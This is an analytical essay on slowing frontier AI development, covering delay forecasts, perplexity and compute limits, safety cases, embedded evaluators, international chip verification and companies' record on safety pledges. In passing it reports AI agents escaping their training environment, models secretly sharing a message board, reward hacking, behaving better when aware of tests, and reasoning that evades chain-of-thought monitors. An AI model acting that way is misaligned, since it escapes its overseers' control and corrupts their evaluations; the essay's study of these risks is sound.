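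The delay estimates are somewhat less fragile than the dates, because an error that affects the forecast both with and without a policy partly cancels out. But an error about what drives progress would still distort them. If Tadepalli is right, a waiting period restricts a less important cause of the acceleration and would produce a shorter delay than the table shows. A compute cap would then look better by comparison. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also gives some reason to expect compute limits to have a large effect, since it argues that growth in computing power may have driven the rise in time horizons up to 2025. Under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, models that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. But the study predates the acceleration METR found in 2026.

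### How much time alignment needs

Amodei hopes for a year or two, the AI Futures Project wants many years, and Yudkowsky and Soares think no amount of time would be enough with current methods. None of these views comes from a model like the one behind the delay estimates.

Amodei names ways careful work could lower the risk but does not explain why a year or two of it would be enough. Lifland does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, and he calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". His view is a reason to doubt the short estimate, but it doesn't show how many years the work would take. If MIRI is right that the hardest problems have yet to appear, progress on today's models is weak evidence of how much time remains.

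Automated alignment research might reduce the time needed, but by how much depends on which parts of the work AI can do. ronbodkin expects AI to improve faster at research tasks with easily checked results than at tasks that are hard to supervise. If that holds for alignment research, AI agents could save a lot of time on problems that researchers have already defined and can score. But if the main difficulty is deciding which problems matter, or recognising a solution that no test can confirm, people will still have to do much of the work. Capabilities research may be limited in the same way, as ronbodkin's model assumes, in which case dangerous AI would also take longer to arrive.

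Giving safety research more computing power could also help. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI company that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, without delaying any new capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this cuts it to 51%, and if it is 25%, to 14%. Also taking computing power from capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. The starting figures are assumptions, as is the idea that more safety research steadily reduces the danger. If that idea is right, companies could reduce the risk considerably without slowing down, by moving computing power from customers to safety research.

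### Expert estimates of the risk

Most published estimates of the risk by people close to the field are between a few per cent and about 40%. The median from the large survey of AI researchers is near the bottom of that range, and Thomas's figure is at the top. The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley recalls Amodei repeatedly giving 15% to 25%. Soares is far more pessimistic.

These estimates cover different outcomes. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans, while the survey question and Thomas's estimate also include outcomes about as bad. MacAskill's range is for an AI takeover, which some people might survive. The figure RogerDearnaley attributes to Amodei is for "doom", a word people in the field use loosely.

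People can read the same evidence about current models and still arrive at very different estimates of extinction risk, because they must also make judgements about systems that do not exist yet, and their disagreements multiply. Suppose extinction requires that superintelligence arrives within a certain period, that its aims are wrong, and that it kills everyone as a result. Someone who gives each of these three steps a 50% chance, given the steps before it, gets a total of 12.5%. At 80% per step the total is 51%, and at 20% it is below 1%.

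Some experts have become more worried about timing since METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that if the leading company has not solved alignment by the time AI research speeds up, avoiding catastrophe will often depend on a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to twelve months. These warnings are about when the danger could arrive, so someone could accept them and still think disaster is unlikely.

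Headline estimates of extinction risk are hard to use in judging a slowdown, because people rarely say what pace of development they are assuming. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might expect an extra year to lower it to 19% or to 5%, and the benefit of the year is the size of that drop.

### Whether every extra month helps

In Gan's model, risk falls gradually as safety research accumulates. Yudkowsky and Soares think risk hardly changes until somebody finds a method that works for superintelligence. These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because nobody knows when such a method will arrive.

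Let *t* be the date when dangerous AI would arrive without a slowdown, *d* the length of the delay, and *S* the date when researchers find a working method. If developers build dangerous AI before *S*, disaster follows. The delay prevents it only if

*t* < *S* ≤ *t* + *d*.

The benefit of the delay is the probability that *S* falls in that interval. As an illustration, if *S* is equally likely to fall at any point in the ten years after *t*, a one-year delay reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, a two-month delay by about 1.7, and a delay of two or three days by less than 0.1. If *S* is equally likely to fall at any point in fifty years instead, a one-year delay reduces the risk by only 2 points. If the method is certain to take at least twenty years, the first twenty years of delay don't reduce the risk unless they lead to more delay. None of the companies' measures would then give researchers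 enough time, though they might still give governments time to agree on a longer delay.

The calculation assumes that the slowdown does not also delay *S*. If alignment researchers depend on stronger AI tools, slower capabilities research will postpone those tools, and a one-year delay will give the researchers less than a year of extra progress.

A slow pace also adds risk, because people spend longer with models that are already dangerous. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one example of a legal limit, that a company should create less than a 1% existential risk per month. If the risk stayed at 1% a month, it would add up to about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. A long slowdown therefore has to reduce the monthly risk over time. This is why the AI Futures Project wants to spend the extra years on alignment and why MIRI wants to stop well before models become that dangerous.

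The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) finds that, for people alive today, the best strategy is often to reach highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers would have the most informative models to study and the best tools for studying them. But the plan requires people to recognise when to pause and to keep the new system contained while they work, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their training environment in September.

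*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends against a single complete pause for a similar reason. Nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable, and a pause that comes too early gives researchers less useful models to work with. The paper suggests limits that people can tighten or relax as they learn more, such as a cap on computing power that rises at an adjustable rate. If Christiano's estimate of six to twelve months is right, governments and companies have very little time left to set up such a limit.

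## Whether a limit can be measured and checked

A company's promise or a law can't bind anyone if nobody can measure the limit it sets. For example, the year of delay that forecasters expect from a compute cap depends on someone being able to measure how much computing power each company uses for research. People have proposed four main ways to measure a limit, and a checker would need different information for each.

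| Yardstick | What it measures | When the result is available | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | How badly a model predicts text it has not seen | During and after pretraining | The model and an agreed set of test text |
| Capability tests | How well a model performs tasks | After training | The model, even if the company has not released it |
| Computing power | The size of a training run, or the share of a company's chips doing research | Before and during the work | A count of the chips and records of what they did |
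| Safety case | Whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough for a given use | Before training or use | The developer's evidence and experts who can judge it |

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict.

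A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

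log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

Suppose a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 10%, 40% and 5%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, so the log-perplexity, their average, is about 2.1. A better model that gives 20%, 50% and 10% scores about 1.5. A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero.

OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, scores 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November scores 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token about 37%, and Astra gives it about 47%. (The typical value here is the geometric mean.)

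Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when scores reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70, which correspond to a typical probability of about 50%. The unreleased model's score is already almost halfway from Astra's to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable in that range, as models more often recognise that they are being tested.

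By the time anyone first uses such models, he wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in their safety cases. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", and would then set further limits.

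Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. The method fails if a model can reason without writing its thoughts down, or can control what it writes. A successor would have to work on such models.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should begin. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is Pachocki's forecast of when new capabilities will appear, and developers could set the limit above or below it. They would also have to decide how well a new monitoring method must work before it counts as the milestone. Altman hoped the field could agree on common limits and linked the idea to the standards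 that companies had promised to set in the White House accord.

Log-perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached the top score on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which OpenAI's agents escaped their training environment. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to build limits around. But Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A lower score therefore shows that a model predicts better, but not whether it has become dangerous.

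### Different units and private test data

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. David Manheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look much closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 117 for each. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their models score 0.90 and 0.65, and the second has apparently gone past Pachocki's range. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. In reply to Manheim's objection, Yo Shavit and others said that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Manheim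 thought that a company acting in good faith would not have left its rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting.

The choice of test text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its models on computer code that it had kept out of their training data, and acknowledged that the sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the published curve might come from the measurement itself. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible. He also reported a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for the change it made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text.

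Anthropic tests its models on its own data and reports the results in its own units. On its scale, the first Claude model scored 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scores 0.237. A limit of 0.70 would be meaningless on that scale. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

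Mowshowitz thinks this matters little at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. That trend is enough to track progress, but a common limit needs either a test on text that no participating developer has trained on, run by a trusted party, or a separate figure for each company and an agreement that the figures are equally strict.

### What later training adds

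Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its scores, which developers usually keep secret. He agrees with Pachocki that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers log-perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

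The score's most serious problem is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the score with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining score, on the developer's own scale (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
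| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining scores as GPT-4o but were far more capable. A limit of 0.89 on that score would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that the score tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

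The relationship between the pretraining score and capability has also changed over time. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's score had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the capability index. Earlier, the index sped up while the score barely changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly moved in the following year and a half. The same drop in the score can therefore accompany a large or small gain in capability.

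A limit on pretraining could still slow progress. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose developers publish the weights. Among models with equal pretraining scores, the capability index rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If frontier models behave the same way, a limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain. Companies under a limit would probably put more effort into later training than the companies in the data did, which would make the slowdown smaller.

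The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer loses almost nothing if its pretraining score gets worse, because customers do not buy a model for that score. To get a poor result on capability tests, by contrast, it would have to weaken its product or lie about it. Manheim partly disagrees, because he thinks the pretraining score is harder to distort than most other measures, except for a company determined to sabotage it. He still considers any limit that covers only pretraining "fundamentally insufficient", and would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

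The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Kaplan expects companies to respond by applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed rewards in even one can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. As evidence, he compared four recent Claude models that went through later training together. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, models with larger pretrained bases had lower (better) scores: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

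Four models from one company are thin evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. In support of Pachocki, OpenAI has found that models can do more without a written chain of thought as their pretraining scores fall, which is a reason to limit pretraining until better monitoring exists. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the monitoring models will improve too. This assumes that they will keep up with the models they monitor, which the four scores do not test.

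### Capability tests

Kaplan would keep the pretraining score as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for models that have finished training, a set of tests of whether a model can get past the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests without naming one. Kaplan's reply answers that complaint, but he does not propose a value at which anyone should stop.

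Kaplan's choice of measure is not obviously self-serving. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so Anthropic would probably reach a limit on capability first. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings. Any rule based on such tests would have to specify the tools and computing power that the tester gives a model, since the result depends on both.

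Capability tests also come late, because the model already exists by the time a company has a result, and staff can use it for research before anyone outside knows about it. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November model is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally, and its lead over Fable 5.2 is larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A limit that applied only to public releases would not cover the models most likely to speed up AI research.

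### Computing power

Existing laws mostly rely on a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and no one has to agree on a test.

On the day of Kaplan's reply, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less, including models that had advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress. McCandlish added that the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident because they relied on the threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers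 to 10²⁵, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than most rivals'.

Lowering the compute limit helps only until algorithms improve again. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

A compute cap like the one the AI Futures Project wants is less vulnerable to this problem, because it limits all the computing power a company uses for capabilities research. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, for producing training data and for reinforcement learning. Even if a company could train its models with little computing power, the cap would still restrict its experiments.

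Besides adding up the size of a run, someone checking a cap has to count the company's chips and sort their work into capabilities research, safety research and service to customers. Some experiments serve two of these purposes, so an inspector would need written rules for doubtful cases and enough access to see what the experiments were for.

### Limits tied to safety cases

None of these numbers shows whether a model is safe. Amodei proposes blocking models whose safety lags behind their abilities. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. He wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

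This approach is attractive because it bases the limit directly on danger, whereas a compute cap slows careful and careless companies by the same amount. A company with strong safeguards could continue, and a careless one would have to stop until it improved, so companies would have a reason to invest in safety.

The AI Futures Project's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* argues against relying on safety cases to pace AI development for now. Lifland thinks risk assessment is too weak to settle which models are safe, but would still give the government the power to block models, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

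A safety case might claim that a model will do no serious harm because a monitor would catch it first, and cite tests in which the monitor caught almost every attempt. A reviewer has to judge whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests, and whether the next version will be harder to monitor. Pachocki expects both problems to grow as models approach his 0.68 to 0.70 range, so safety cases would become less reliable just as developers needed them most.

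Manheim's own proposal has the same difficulty when developers want to resume. They could use log-perplexity to decide when to stop, but they would need to make a judgement about monitoring before starting again. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that researchers will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would limit AI research with compute caps or, failing that, waiting periods. He argues that a company that only stops training stronger models keeps discovering better methods, which it can use once the limit ends.

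Compute caps also require such judgements eventually. Officials must decide whether to lower, keep or lift a cap, and a good decision depends on how safe the next models are likely to be. But a cap can start before anyone knows how to assess that, so it is the better tool for an immediate slowdown. If researchers learn how to make the evidence in safety cases reliable, a safety case would be a better way to decide when the slowdown should end.

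### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Checking most of these measures requires someone working inside the company. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Kaplan wants them to test unreleased models directly, especially those most likely to speed up AI research. OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators, 机器之心 reports, and Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November.

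METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration gives some idea of what researchers can learn from inside access, since nobody could have estimated this as well from public models alone. But METR left the detailed evidence out of its report, so other researchers have to trust its judgement or work from much weaker data.

Anthropic's two November promises are fairly easy to check from inside the company. An evaluator with access to the records of its computing clusters could confirm that the delayed pretraining run did not begin before January. The evaluator could also use those records, together with interviews, to check whether staff waited 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. An evaluator could also run an agreed test on an unreleased model and report the score without publishing the model or the company's methods.

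Other parts of the promises require judgement. Somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier and so trigger the waiting period, and which research counts as capabilities work when it overlaps with safety. It is also not simple to establish whether the six-week delay changed anything. Records can show when a run started, but evaluators would have to reconstruct the company's earlier plans to judge when it would otherwise have started.

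An evaluator with full access can still miss a problem. For months, OpenAI's own staff did not know that models in training were sharing a message board. Full access also does not let an evaluator confirm that a model's aims are safe, because researchers have no reliable way to do this. The evaluator can still report what tests the company ran, whether it followed its own rules, and what went wrong.

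Evaluators at Anthropic also learn nothing about the pace at Google or xAI. A conditional pause would need comparable teams at every company involved and a way for them to share findings without revealing trade secrets. The law Amodei wants would require every frontier company to give evaluators such access, and would stop a company from withdrawing it when the findings became inconvenient.

### Checking a limit between countries

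An American government could order American companies to keep records and punish them for false ones. It could not do the same in China, and neither government is likely to accept a report from evaluators whom the other side's companies had chosen. Scher and colleagues therefore base their draft agreement on things that each country could verify for itself, mainly AI chips. Chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Checking a limit on training would involve four kinds of work:

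1. Governments find the chips that already exist. They combine companies' mandatory reports with sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence, and information from whistleblowers.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.
3. Monitors establish what the chips in each data centre are doing. First they have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one.
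4. Inspectors visit at short notice when something does not match the declarations.

The third task is the least developed. Scher and colleagues want countries to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips that would report how people use the chips. Until those exist, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to the chips. Better mechanisms would allow more use of AI with fewer inspections.

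Arms control is only a partial model for checking limits on AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite because silos are large, stay in place and have one purpose. Satellites can also spot a big data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. A training run also lasts only weeks or months, so it may be over before the next inspection, and it leaves behind a file that people can copy.

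Small sites are harder still to find. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows outside a monitored facility, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary AI servers. Satellite images and electricity bills are unlikely to reveal a site that small, so the agreement depends on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections to find it. But a site that size is also slow, which gives inspectors time.

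backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called McCandlish's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders believed, more clusters are large enough to do so. Running at full speed, about 13,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 1,300. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as the plan's designers hoped.

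Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had described most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more computing power. He guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if newer methods cut that by two-thirds, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. What this means for an agreement depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows yet.

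MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundredth of the figure McCandlish gave, so it leaves a wider margin. But if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, that margin will be gone in a little over four years. Restrictions on research could extend it, but research is much harder to check than chips, because a better algorithm can start as a few people's idea and does not show up in a data centre's electricity use. Scher and colleagues also warn that monitoring would get harder the longer governments wait to begin, because of faster AI research, the spread of hardware and a less concentrated chip industry.

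## Whether companies have kept voluntary promises

Evaluators can report that a company has broken a promise, but they cannot make the company keep it. The case for voluntary steps therefore depends on what companies do when a promise becomes hard to keep. AI developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked many of these. Most were easy to keep, such as publishing a description of a model's limitations. There is far less evidence about promises to stop training.

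### The White House commitments of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made the same eight commitments to the Biden administration, none of which was to slow down or stop developing AI. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what each company had done and searched its public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question if its documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

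OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia 50%, and Apple, the last to sign, 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies tended to score well where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The highest average, 92%, was for marking sound and images made by AI, but many companies got those points automatically because they had no models that made either. Companies averaged 17% or 23% on protecting model weights, which is expensive and brings in no customers. The correct figure depends on which of the paper's two conflicting scores for Palantir is right. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

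These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published nothing on the subject, and just one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues thought encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of abuse. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, since it may have been doing the same things before it signed.

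### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise much closer to a pause. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Twenty companies eventually signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so it can avoid stopping by setting the thresholds too high or overrating the safeguards.

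The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks, which should have been easy. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies promised in the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new. The scores don't measure whether companies kept their promises, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to determine because the wording was so vague.

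*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow their own frameworks, because this is often unclear. Anthropic and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, had already agreed to commission such reviews.

None of this work tests whether companies would keep the Seoul promise to stop. That can be tested only if a company concludes that one of its models has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards are inadequate.

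### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using a scale on which an A is worth 4 points. AI experts do the grading, although the institute itself campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These are the main results from July 2026:

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
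|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies had gotten worse since the winter, and only Meta had improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

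The index covers much more than promises. A company can get a bad grade for harms its products cause today or for never having promised much, so the index is better evidence of how seriously companies take safety than of whether they keep their word. The three American companies at the top got at least a C for their safety frameworks but no better than a D+ for existential safety, so the experts evidently did not think a decent framework was enough to deal with the largest risks.

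### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that promised to pause and, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, later dropped the promise. The article quotes Anthropic's September 2023 scaling policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

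Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that unconditional commitment. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include making a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained at each dangerous level of ability. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally.

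The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, the policy defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
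- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which nobody can show that their models are safe. The companies' critics fear this situation most, and the old policy, as written, did cover it.

The company argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the policy. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials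 took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. American politics had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later models. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

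Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

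Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on when it withdrew the pledge. Anthropic wrote that rivals had not yet been able to overtake a company that had paused, and that it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels. By that account, it withdrew the pledge before the pledge ever required a pause. That is more honest than ignoring the pledge would have been, but anyone who was counting on it has still lost it, because the company expected the pledge to put it at a disadvantage.

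Anthropic could change the replacement too. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. By 8 July the company was on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

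Anthropic replaced the pledge it dropped with duties that are easier to check. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade its progress on them, and pay for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's procedures. The goals are not commitments, and the review does not assess whether the results were safe.

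### The August risk report

Anthropic published the second of these risk reports in August. In the public version, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had access to a private version and found that Anthropic was less certain in it. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup of more than two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

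A factor of 1.97 is just below the factor of two at which the February policy starts to impose stricter duties. Both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on having a model at that level, and so does the requirement to get an outside review of a heavily redacted report. The company's own estimate therefore helps determine whether its promises apply.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had raised a related objection to Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, saying that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all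 of it. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Anthropic had promised that its risk reports would be "direct, candid, and informative". The August statement was defensible as a central estimate, but it left out the company's own doubts about an important point.

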